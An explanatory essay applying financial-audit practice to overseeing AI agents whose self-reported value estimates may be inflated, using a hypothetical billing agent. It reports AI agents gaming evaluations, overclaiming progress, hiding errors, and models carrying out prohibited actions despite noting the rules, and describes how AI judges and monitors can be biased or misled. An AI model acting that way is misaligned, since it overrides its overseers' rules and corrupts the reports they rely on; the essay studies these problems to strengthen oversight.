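The accounting comparison is weakest on intent. Velissaris misstated values deliberately, but a trained agent may only be producing the kind of work that scored well in the past. The optimiser in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for example, had no intent to mislead with its 80.0%.

Some evidence points directly to training as a cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also gave identical tasks to two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more cheating.

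Some agent misconduct is less innocent. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models' reasoning included the relevant rule when they broke it. This is closer to what the managers did, though it doesn't show that the models had a manager's reasons.

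An auditor who suspects a manager can look for a motive, such as a bonus or a fundraising date, and for an attempt to hide something. An agent shaped by selection may have neither, so the better clue for an overseer is whatever the judge rewarded during training, where the work is most likely to look better than it is. An overseer also can't take the absence of deceit as evidence that a value estimate is right. Cheating that begins by accident may also spread. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

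## Auditing the estimates

An agent's work can look better than it is without any deceit, so somebody other than the agent has to test its value estimates. Companies hire outside auditors to test the figures in their accounts. For figures that depend on judgement, auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2501*, a standard set by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

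Under AS 2501, an auditor can test the process behind an estimate, form an independent expectation of the figure, examine later events, such as the sale of an asset whose value was estimated, or combine these approaches. An overseer of half-finished work has few later events to examine, and so relies mostly on the first two approaches.

At the end of week two, the billing agent has written the code and claims that the system has a 0.75 chance of getting through its year. The overseer has to decide whether to record that figure.

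### Testing how the agent reached its figure

An auditor who tests the process examines the methods, data and significant assumptions behind the estimate. Each has an equivalent in agent work.

| What the auditor examines | Question about a company's estimate | Check on the billing agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Does the method follow the accounting rules and suit the asset? If the company changed it, why? | Does the figure estimate the chance of a good year, or only the share of tests passed? Has the agent changed its method since the last checkpoint? |
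| Data | Are the data accurate and complete? Has their source changed? | Do the logs show the same rollouts that the agent used? |
| Significant assumptions | Does each have a reasonable basis, and do they fit together? | What must be true for 0.75 to be right, and what is the evidence for it? |
| Sensitivity | How far would the figure move under other likely assumptions? | What is the estimate if each assumption changes in turn? |

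Suppose the agent's notes show that 0.75 comes from 6 successes in 8 rollouts, but the logs contain 20 rollouts, with 12 successes. The agent counted only the 8 in which it recalculated last year's invoices before switching the customers over. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because those are the right rollouts to use if the agent is going to recalculate the invoices first this time. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that it will.

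Auditors pay particular attention to such assumptions. Under AS 2501, an assumption is ordinarily significant if a small change in it can greatly change the estimate, if it is easy to bias, if it involves unobservable data, or if it depends on the company's intentions. To test an intention, the auditor considers whether the company has done what it said it would in the past, what its written plans contain, what reasons it gives, and whether it can do what it intends. The billing overseer can test the agent's intentions in the same way. The agent ran the check in only 8 of 20 rollouts, and if its written plan for week three doesn't mention the check, that is further reason to doubt that the agent will run it.

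To see how much this matters, the overseer can write the estimate in terms of p, the chance that the agent runs the check:

V = 0.75p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.25p

The agent's figure requires p = 1. At the 40% seen in the rollouts, the estimate is 0.60.

Some estimates are too sensitive for any audit to make them precise. *Are Extensive Audits “Good News”?* (Mohrmann, Riepe and Stefani, 2013) cites the bank Wells Fargo, which reported in 2008 that a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of its mortgage-backed securities by $8.8 billion. A rise of less than 0.04 points would have changed the value enough to matter in an audit.

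If an AI judge produced the estimate, the judge's instructions are another input to vary. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even slight changes to a scoring prompt can change the score of the same response, and that the order of the rubric's criteria is one source of bias. If reversing the order of the criteria lowers the billing score from 0.75 to 0.65, the overseer should not treat the drop as information about the billing system.

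Testing the process can also reveal faults invisible in the finished work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies of a customer-service benchmark in which checks on the final state gave credit to agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing. But a careful process can still produce a wrong figure, for example if the simulator leaves out a common fault.

### Forming an independent figure

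An auditor who forms an independent expectation uses some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions. They must test any data they take from the company and have a reasonable basis for their own assumptions. If they arrive at a range, it must have enough evidence behind it and contain only reasonable outcomes, so they can't widen it just to include the company's figure.

Suppose a reviewer builds a separate simulation of the billing system's year and runs a larger set of rollouts. As before, the systems succeed 75% of the time with the invoice check and 50% without it. The agent runs the check 60% of the time when it has an extra week, 40% on the current schedule, and never when it is running late. Nobody knows yet whether the schedule will hold, so the reviewer supports a range of 0.50 to 0.65 for the probability of success, with 0.60 as the best single estimate.

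To find the cause of the disagreement, the reviewer can put the agent's inputs into their own calculation one at a time.

| Reviewer's calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| With the reviewer's own inputs | 0.60 |
| With the agent's simulator instead | 0.61 |
| With the agent's invoice data instead | 0.60 |
| With the agent's assumption that it always runs the check | 0.75 |

Almost the whole gap comes from one assumption, so the overseer and the agent don't need to argue about the simulator.

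Under *AS 2810*, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, a company's figure that lies outside the supported range is misstated by its distance from the nearest reasonable figure. Here that is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, and a company could correct its accounts by recording 0.65. An overseer should instead record 0.60 and note the range beside it. The accounting rule leaves managers some discretion because they are responsible for the accounts, but an overseer has no reason to give an agent the same discretion. If overseers lowered every excessive claim only to the top of the range, agents that overclaimed would score better than agents that gave their best estimate.

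The choice also affects training. If the developer rewards changes in estimated value and the project started at 0.40, the agent receives a reward of 0.20 for writing the code instead of the 0.35 it claimed.

An overseer, unlike an auditor, can make the assumption true. If the overseer orders the agent to run the invoice check before the switch, and makes sure that it does, 0.75 becomes the right estimate.

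### Estimates that all lean one way

Auditors also have to consider a company's estimates together. Suppose agents value ten projects, and every claim lies inside the reviewer's range but 0.05 above the reviewer's best figure. None of the claims is a misstatement, but if each were equally likely to fall above or below the best figure, all ten would fall above it only about once in a thousand times. Under AS 2810, a pattern like this, which JPMorgan's London desk also produced, should lead the auditor to ask whether management is biased.

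An auditor should also notice if a company's estimates are at the low end of their ranges one year and at the high end the next, because the company can use this shift to reach a desired profit. An agent rewarded for changes in estimated value has a similar opportunity if it supplies the estimates. It can claim 0.50 at one checkpoint and 0.65 at the next, and receive a reward of 0.15 without improving anything. Potential-based shaping doesn't remove this incentive if the agent can lower the starting estimate, because its total reward is the final result minus that estimate. The reviewer should therefore set the starting estimate.

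### Choosing which checkpoints to audit

Few overseers can afford a full review of every checkpoint. Suppose five checkpoints have inflated estimates and the overseer audits each checkpoint with probability q. The chance of auditing at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

This is 41% at q = 10% and 83% at q = 30%. The overseer should choose checkpoints at random, because otherwise an agent could prepare for the ones it expects to be audited.

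These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every inflated estimate they examine. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a serious error. If the reviewer spots only half of the inflated estimates they examine, the chances fall to 23% and 56%.

Three other practices in AS 2315 carry over well:

- **Examine the most important items in full.** The overseer should always audit the checkpoint before the customers move to the new system, because a mistake there is expensive to undo.
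- **Sample from a complete list.** An auditor can't find missing debts by sampling the debts that a company has recorded. Similarly, an overseer who samples steps from the agent's progress report won't find the steps it skipped, and should draw from the project's requirements instead.
- **Apply the errors to the rest.** If 20 random audits out of 200 checkpoints find estimates that are too high by 0.80 in total, the best guess for all 200 is 8.0, or 0.04 each.

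Random audits can also correct an AI judge that scores every run. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied judges whose error rates vary with the kind of run. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges correctly identified 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An overseer who measured a judge's accuracy on short runs would misinterpret its scores on long ones.

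In its simplest form, when every run has the same chance of an audit, their correction is

corrected success rate = average prediction for all runs + average of (human verdict − prediction) in the audited runs

If the predicted probabilities of success average 75% and human reviewers find success 15 percentage points less often than predicted, the corrected success rate is 60%. Choosing the reviewed cases at random keeps this correction unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

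Ameur and colleagues tested random audits on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Adjusting every agent's score by the same average error rates for the judge left a bias of up to 0.245 and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. Random audits kept the bias below 0.003. In a harder test, auditing 12% of runs left an average error of about 0.02. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of run left an average error of about 0.08, even with 4,800 human labels.

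The method assumes that the human verdict is right. Its reviewers could label finished runs as successes or failures, but a reviewer in week two of the billing project can only give an opinion. Random audits would align the AI judge's scores with the reviewer's opinions but wouldn't correct the reviewer's mistakes.

An overseer also shouldn't keep auditing until the result looks satisfactory. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, only 53.5% of simulated sequences had intervals that all contained the true rate. The overseer can avoid this problem by fixing the number of audits in advance or by using wider intervals designed for repeated checks.

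If a developer uses audit findings in training, the agent may learn to satisfy the auditors, just as other agents have learned to satisfy AI judges. Keeping some audits out of training leaves the overseer with a test that the agent has not been directly trained to pass.

### Keeping the reviewer independent

In a bank, the traders who bought an asset usually provide its first valuation. A separate unit then checks the prices and model inputs, a process called independent price verification. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, and its guidance *Accounting issues* (2026) states that this unit should find its prices independently of the traders and that the traders should not give final approval. The Central Bank of the UAE's rules require this verification at least monthly, to reveal any error or bias in the daily values. A separate unit is not enough if it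 is too close to the traders, as JPMorgan's was.

Some large audit firms also have central pricing desks that collect prices or develop estimates for audit teams across the firm, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019). A company with many agents could have one group value all its billing projects. That group could more easily notice when two similar projects rely on different assumptions.

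When a company uses an outside pricing service, the auditor should consider whether management can control or significantly influence the service. A formal process for challenging prices doesn't by itself count as influence under AS 2501, but the ability to edit the service's calculations, which Infinity Q's founder had, should count.

An AI judge can lack independence even if nobody tries to influence it, because it may share the agent's underlying model, evidence or instructions.

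**Shared models.** *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight recent models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other models gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 2.94 places.

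Two remedies made little difference. The bias was 1.26 places when the researchers removed the scoring rubric. It was slightly smaller when they revealed who wrote each answer, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias. The models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models ranked their own answers higher than other models did, but not which rankings were right.

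A different model from the same family may not be an independent judge either. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models in 9,312 comparisons, with no judge scoring its own output. Qwen judges preferred answers from Qwen models 62.0% of the time, while judges from other families preferred the same answers 54.4% of the time. After correction for quality, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges found text from their own family more predictable, and controlling for that predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%.

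The size of the bias depends on the models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small bias in Llama. These studies compared answers to short prompts or conversations, so they don't show how much a related judge would inflate the estimate for a billing system, but they give an overseer good reason to choose a judge from another family.

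Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the error of an estimate from three AI judges roughly quadrupled as their mistakes became more alike. Having humans audit a random 10% of runs kept the error below 0.01.

A judge from another model family can still misjudge the work if it sees only what the agent shows it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change its work while a hidden simulation of users measured whether each change helped. The agent called all 54 changes improvements, but 56% of them had no effect or made things worse. A strong AI judge could read the full work and every change, but not the simulation's results. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

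The judge accepted no such failures on another task, where it could verify success from the work itself. The pilot was small, but it supports giving the billing judge direct access to the databases and old invoices.

If an agent and its judge use the same narrow definition of success, both will miss the failures it leaves out, as with the one-month invoice test. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to write the judge's instructions separately. The method keeps the judge's model fixed and revises its rubric against past runs whose true outcomes are known. A company could do this with its forty finished billing systems, though forty is a small sample and an older model built them.

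### How audits of estimates fail

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists the five most common mistakes that PCAOB staff found in tests of significant assumptions when they inspected firms that audit smaller companies. The billing overseer could make all five.

| What auditors failed to do | The same failure with the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Judge whether assumptions were reasonable, beyond tracing them to source data | Confirm that the eight rollouts took place, but not ask whether they are the right eight |
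| Identify the significant assumptions | Accept 0.75 without noticing that it depends on the invoice check |
| Do more than question management or repeat its arithmetic | Ask the agent if it is confident and confirm that 6/8 is 0.75 |
| Evaluate whether the method was appropriate | Treat the share of tests passed as a chance of success |
| Understand how management had tested the estimate's sensitivity | Never learn what happens to the estimate if the agent skips the check |

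The 2019 SEC notice setting out the current version of AS 2501 reported numerous deficiencies of this kind at both large and small firms. PCAOB staff were still finding them in 2025, more than four years after the new standard took effect. Neither document gives a deficiency rate, so they don't show whether audits have improved.

Both documents also warn that auditors may anchor on management's estimate, that is, start from it and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. AI judges can do something similar. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which they had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the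 most, by 0.71 points on average.

The same researchers gave GPT-4.1 messages that an earlier model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it saw only the messages, but only 11.3% when it also saw the earlier wrong labels. Telling it to ignore the earlier verdict helped in a related test with correctly classified messages, but not in the only scoring task they tried. Earlier verdicts had the least effect on code review, about 0.05 points, and the models are no longer current, so a modern judge of billing code may be less susceptible. The earlier scores were also all low, whereas an agent's claim is likely to be high.

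The simplest safeguard is to withhold the agent's figure from reviewers until they have recorded their own estimate. Financial auditors can't work fully independently in this way, because AS 2501 requires an independent expectation to take the company's process and assumptions into account. But the billing reviewer can examine the code and record a range of 0.50 to 0.65 before learning that the agent claimed 0.75, then read the agent's calculation to explain the difference.

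Evidence is mixed on whether auditors restrain bias in Level 3 values. *Fool's gold or value for money?* (Mohrmann, Riepe and Stefani, 2019) studied 363 US banks from 2008 to 2011. Banks audited by one of the four largest audit firms held about a third less in Level 3 assets than other banks. The researchers think these auditors made banks use market data where it existed and allowed Level 3 values only for the assets hardest to trade. Investors discounted the remaining Level 3 assets more heavily, which fits that explanation.

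Smaller auditors seemed to allow more Level 3 values and charge for the added risk. When their clients paid unexpectedly high audit fees, investors tended to discount those clients' Level 3 assets more, so investors apparently did not take a more expensive audit as a sign of more reliable values. The study compares banks' asset values with share prices, not with the cash that the assets eventually produced. The results could also partly reflect different kinds of banks choosing different auditors, although they were similar when the researchers matched comparable banks.

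The clearest effect in this study is therefore on how often banks used judgement. There is less evidence that auditors made those judgements more accurate. An overseer can likewise limit the use of judgement by refusing to accept an opinion where a direct check is possible.

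## Correcting the estimates when results arrive, or never do

A reviewer who values the billing system at 0.60 may be as wrong as an agent that claims 0.75, and nobody will know for a year. When results arrive, the overseer can run a lookback, which compares past value estimates with what happened. A lookback needs many projects, because one failure is hardly any evidence against an estimate of 0.70.

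### Scoring past estimates

The overseer first groups projects with similar estimates. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 70% of the projects valued at 0.70 will have succeeded, and about 40% of those valued at 0.40.

Good calibration isn't enough. Suppose half of a company's projects have a 0.90 chance of success and half have a 0.50 chance. An overseer who values every project at 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the safe projects from the risky ones. The Brier score penalises both kinds of failing:

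Brier score = average of (estimate − result)²

Lower scores are better. An overseer who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25. The overseer who answers 0.70 every time can expect 0.21, and one who gives each project's true chance can expect 0.17.

The Brier score also favours honest estimates. If a system has a 0.60 chance of getting through its year, an estimate of 0.60 has an expected score of 0.24, while an estimate of 1.00 has an expected score of 0.40. An agent rewarded for a low score can therefore expect to do worse if it overclaims.

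In a yearly lookback under the PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, auditors compare the previous year's estimates most exposed to fraud with actual results to see whether management's judgments may be biased. The review is not meant to fault professional judgments that auditors based on the information available at the time. The billing overseer needs the same restraint, because a failed system doesn't show that the engineer who valued it at 0.70 was careless. The overseer should also save each estimate and its assumptions the day it is made, since after a failure it is easy to remember having had doubts.

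A late result may reflect events that nobody could have factored into an estimate in week three. Under AS 2501, the PCAOB accepts later events as evidence about an estimate only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the estimate's date, and it warns that conditions are more likely to have changed as more time passes. Auditors look at events between the balance sheet date and their own report, as the SEC's 2019 notice describes. That gap is usually short, but for a billing system, conditions can change over a full year.

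The cause of a failure matters more than its date. A failure that the company's own engineers cause by rewriting the tax rules is poor evidence about the agent's code, but a renewal fault that surfaces in month eleven is strong evidence because it was already there when the overseer valued the system. The overseer can count the results in two ways. Counting every failure tests the estimate, which should have allowed for the chance that the tax rules would change. Counting only the projects whose results weren't caused by someone other than the agent tests the agent's work. This second count must also exclude successes that depended on someone else's rescue, or it will overstate how well the agent did.

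### Projects without a result

Suppose the company gave each of 100 projects a 0.70 chance of success. A year later, 55 have succeeded, 25 have failed, and the company has retired the other 20 early. Among the 80 projects with results, the success rate is 55/80, or 0.69, and the Brier score is 0.215. That success rate nearly matches the estimate, but it holds for all 100 projects only if the retired ones would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest.

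| If the 20 retired systems had run for their full year | Successes out of 100 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them would have failed | 55 | 0.55 |
| Five would have succeeded | 60 | 0.60 |
| They would have succeeded as often as the others | about 69 | 0.69 |
| All of them would have succeeded | 75 | 0.75 |

Companies often retire systems because they cause trouble, so the upper rows are plausible. If five would have succeeded, the estimates were too high by 0.10, but the resolved cases show an error of only about 0.01. Collecting more projects of the same kind would not reduce this error, only the sampling error, which is about 0.05 for 80 projects.

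Dropping unresolved cases also gives the agent being judged an incentive to advise the company to retire any system that is struggling. If the company had retired 10 of the 25 failing systems before anyone recorded a failure, the success rate among resolved cases would have risen to 55/70 = 0.79.

It helps to record why each system ended. Suppose the company retired 12 of the 20 because of mergers and 8 because of persistent faults. If the 12 would have succeeded as often as the resolved systems and the 8 would all have failed, the overall rate is 0.63. This rate still depends on assumptions about the retired systems, so the overseer should report the range of 0.55 to 0.75 beside it.

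A lookback can also mislead if the overseer runs it too soon. A billing system can fail in any month but can succeed only at the end of its year. Suppose 100 older systems have finished their year, with 70 successes and 30 failures. Another 100 equally good systems are six months old, with 15 failures so far. Counting every known result gives a success rate of 70/115 = 0.61, which makes a correct estimate of 0.70 look too high.

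In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and showed that a forecaster who knew every true probability still looked miscalibrated until all the due dates had passed. Lehmann also examined 2,018 settled questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had due dates still to come, but including them raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts.

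Lehmann recommends counting only forecasts whose due date has passed. The billing overseer would then leave out the 15 early failures for now, even though they are known to have happened. A better solution, which Lehmann also recommends, is to forecast when failures will happen. If the overseer had predicted 15 failures in the first six months and 15 in the next six, it could have checked half of the forecast after six months.

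### What finance does while it waits

A lookback improves later estimates, but an overseer still has to decide how much reward to give on the current ones. The most cautious approach is to record no gain until it is realised. American accounting rules still treat uncertain gains this way. A company that expects to win a lawsuit generally can't record the damages as income yet, though it must record a probable loss as soon as it can reasonably estimate one. In Britain, a company may report some gains before it realises them, but it can pay dividends only out of realised profits. An overseer can likewise use the estimate of 0.60 to decide whether the project should continue, but give the agent no reward until the year ends.

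IFRS 9, the international standard on financial instruments, restricts the profit a company can report when it first records a contract. Suppose a company pays $9.0 million for the twenty-year electricity contract and its model values the contract at $9.8 million. If the model relies on unobservable inputs, the company can't report the $0.8 million difference as profit immediately. It must defer that amount and recognise it only in response to changes in factors that buyers would consider when setting a price, which can include the passage of time. American rules barred similar first-day profits on derivatives in 2002, after Enron's collapse, but a 2006 standard removed the bar.

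The billing agent's developer could similarly reward only the part of a rise in estimated value that direct checks support. If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the invoice test justifies half of the increase, the developer would give a reward of 0.10 now and defer the rest. It is hard to tell, though, how much of the rise came from the test.

Valuation reserves allow for uncertainty in an estimate. Under European Union rules, banks with large portfolios at fair value must also calculate a more prudent value, generally one at which they are 90% confident they could sell. They subtract the shortfall from their core capital and leave the fair value in their accounts. For the billing project's 20 rollouts, a 90% margin would reduce the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.46. With 80 rollouts and the same success rate, it would be about 0.53. An uncertain plan would then be less likely to be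 chosen because of a lucky overestimate. The overseer should fix the formula in advance, because a discretionary reserve gives whoever controls it another way to move profits between periods.

European Union rules also require banks to defer at least 40% of bonuses for staff who take significant risks, and at least 60% of very large bonuses, normally over at least four years. Banks can cancel deferred pay or claw back pay already received. In October 2025, British regulators shortened the minimum deferral for the most senior bankers to four years. In the United States, an SEC rule adopted in 2022 requires listed companies that correct certain accounting errors to recover excess incentive pay that executives received in the three years before the correction, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule does not apply merely because an honest estimate turned out to be wrong, since accountants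 treat a revision based on new information as a change of estimate rather than the correction of an error.

Evidence that clawbacks change behaviour is mixed. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu found in 2012 that American companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks later had to correct their accounts less often. In a 2015 study, the same researchers found that managers at such companies manipulated accounting estimates less but instead changed real decisions, for example by cutting research spending to raise current profits. Total earnings management did not fall. These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from other companies in ways that affected the results.

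A developer can copy deferral by storing the record of an agent's run and calculating the reward later. Clawback has no close counterpart. A reward changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and later training builds on those changes. A penalty a year later can discourage the behaviour, but it won't restore the model that would have existed without the reward. The developer could retrain an earlier saved copy, but would lose the other training done that year. Announcing a clawback rule may also change a banker's behaviour immediately, but a developer can't count on a penalty to shape a model until training applies it.

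Rewarding changes in estimated value relies on the final result to cancel any excess reward. This is a weakness in practice because the result may arrive a year later. By then the model may have changed greatly, or the company may have replaced the agent, leaving nobody to apply the correction. Withholding doubtful rewards is safer than giving them and relying on a later correction.

### Whether results should reach the agent's reward

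Auditors use later events as evidence, but Farquhar and colleagues keep them out of MONA's approval reward, because an agent rewarded on later events could earn that reward by hiding errors. These positions are compatible because a result can be evidence about an estimate without being used as a reward.

An overseer who ignored results altogether would keep making the same mistakes. The overseer who gave billing systems without the invoice check an 80% chance of success, when the true chance was 50%, would expect 8 failures in 40 such projects but find about 20.

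A possible compromise is to use those results to correct the overseer rather than to reward the agent. The overseer stops approving plans without the check, and the next agent learns to include it. Neither agent's reward depends on how its own project turned out. If the developer bases the approval rule only on earlier projects and doesn't change it during training, the agent's later states can't affect its approval, so the condition behind MONA's theorem still holds for that training run.

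An agent can still influence the overseer's judgments through the results the overseer learns from. Suppose some agents file disputed invoices as "pending", so their systems record fewer errors. A lookback based on recorded errors would make those designs look more successful. The corrected overseer would then approve such designs, and training would teach the next agents to produce them, even if no agent planned this. MONA would have kept the hack out of one training run, but the overseer's sincere approval would bring it into the next.

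Influence can also enter through selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested short-sighted learners in a game where each action affected the next reward. One action, "cooperate", reduced the learner's immediate reward by 0.5 and added 1 to its reward at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate rewards should avoid it, and with ordinary training the learners almost always did.

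Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's own training still ignored later rewards. In this game cooperation was harmless, but the same process could favour an agent that tampers with evidence now to look better later. A company would create this kind of loop if it trained ten billing agents on approval alone, waited a year and kept the two whose systems recorded the fewest errors.

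Some learners failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs of another training method, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it tended to be cooperating when the benefit of its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited the current action instead of the earlier one. A billing agent that habitually hides errors could benefit in a similar way. Its systems would have clean records, the overseer would judge its next proposal more favorably, and training would reinforce the habit.

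Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's preparation benefits another. This brought cooperation close to the ordinary level in most of their simple tests, though cooperation could still reach 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. Moving learners did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection made users' interests drift faster. A company could similarly assign each stage of a billing project to a different agent, but agents built from the same model may share habits.

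These leaks suggest some conditions for the compromise:

- Someone other than the agents should measure the results, preferably by checking a sample of customers' invoices rather than the system's own error log.
- A person should find out why projects succeeded before changing what the overseer approves.
- The developer should not use the same results to choose which agents to keep.

The last condition is hard to meet, because a company will want to keep the agents whose systems worked. If it selects agents by results, it should treat the selection as a form of outcome-based supervision and look for the hacks that this kind of supervision rewards.

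No experiment has tested the whole arrangement on long projects. Heath's overseer learned from labelled moves in a tiny grid world, not from late results, and had 512 examples in the best run. The billing company has only 40 finished systems, each with far more that could go wrong, so its overseer may improve very slowly. When hacking is the main concern, the compromise is still better than calculating the agent's reward from rollouts or final results, because a bad lesson has to pass through a reviewer before it reaches an agent.

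### Training on results that arrive later

Forecasting offers the best evidence that a model can learn from results that arrive after it answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections and corporate actions. The model saw only news published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. A separate, frozen model read later news to decide what had happened, without seeing the forecast. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecasting model gave to the actual result, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

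On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 0.50 every time, to 0.179. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.22 to 0.10.

Turtel and colleagues didn't have to wait for these results, because the events had already happened when training began. The question periods ranged from days to several weeks. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also used settled questions, more than 2,100 from the prediction market Polymarket, but let the agent search for its own evidence. They based the reward on the Brier score. Calibration improved by 30–40%, while searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained agent forecast better than four leading models,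 including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited only a day for results before training on them. Each evening, their system gave agents a batch of questions due to resolve the next day and stored each agent's searches and forecast. The following evening, it looked up the answers, added the rewards to the stored records and trained the model on them. After eight days, three small open models had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

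The system discarded an average of 35.65% of questions because it could not find their answers at the scheduled time. Some answers were late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. If the discarded questions differed from the rest, the models learned from a biased sample, just as retired billing systems can distort a lookback. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding a question after one failed attempt wastes useful results. They also let agents consult prediction markets, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to look up other people's odds.

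Other researchers urge caution about forecasting models in general. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that information from after the cutoff can leak into tests in many ways and that good test scores may not carry over to real forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained on outcomes for long enough may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, which probably means it has stopped reasoning properly from evidence.

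Even if these gains are real, they don't show that a billing agent can safely learn from its own late results. A forecaster can't change who wins an election, but the billing agent builds the system whose success it predicts. If its only reward were a good Brier score, it could predict failure and then break the system. Forecasting research also provides thousands of results within days or weeks, whereas the company gets a few dozen a year.

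The studies support training the overseer on late results, since valuing somebody else's project is a forecasting task. But the overseer's ratings can affect those results. Krueger and colleagues describe a medical case in which patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Likewise, if engineers give extra attention to every billing system the overseer rates poorly, many of those systems will survive. The warnings will then seem too pessimistic in hindsight, and an overseer corrected using those results may stop giving them. The company should record any extra help and, where the risk is acceptable, withhold the ratings of a few randomly chosen systems from the engineers.

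### When no result will arrive

The company can sometimes create a missing result. It could choose 10 of the 20 retired billing systems at random and keep them running on copies of real orders, without sending their invoices to customers. Suppose 4 of the 10 get through the year. The possible number of successes among all 100 projects then narrows from between 55 and 75 to between 59 and 69, and the best estimate is 63. The choice must be random because the systems that are easiest to keep running are probably also the healthiest.

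Random selection can also cover work the overseer rejected. A lookback normally includes only approved projects, so an overseer who rejects everything below 0.50 never learns whether the projects valued at 0.30 would have failed. The company could approve a few of these projects at random if a failure would do little harm.

This works less well for research. A laboratory could fund the direction its agent recommends and another drawn at random from the rejected ones, then compare them after several years. But if recommended directions succeed 30% of the time and the others 20%, the laboratory would need about 290 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many directions would also end without a clear result. Most laboratories could therefore detect only gross errors in judgement by following a sample.

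Shorter tasks provide results sooner. The company could test its overseer on billing systems for customers who pay monthly, where most renewal faults appear within weeks. It could also give the agent a company's records up to a date two years ago, ask it to build the system, and replay the following year's orders and tax changes. As in the forecasting studies, the hidden events have already happened, so the company must make sure that neither the agent nor the overseer has seen them. A replay also can't show how customers would have reacted to a different system.

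A short task is useful only if it can fail in the same ways as the long one. Monthly customers don't have annual renewals, so an overseer could predict those projects perfectly and still miss the fault that matters most. Running lookbacks on tasks of several lengths can reveal such a gap. If the overseer's estimates are too high by 0.02 for one-month tasks, 0.05 for three-month tasks and 0.09 for six-month tasks, the error for a full year is probably larger. The overseer should lower the year-long estimates and avoid using them as rewards until some of those projects have finished.
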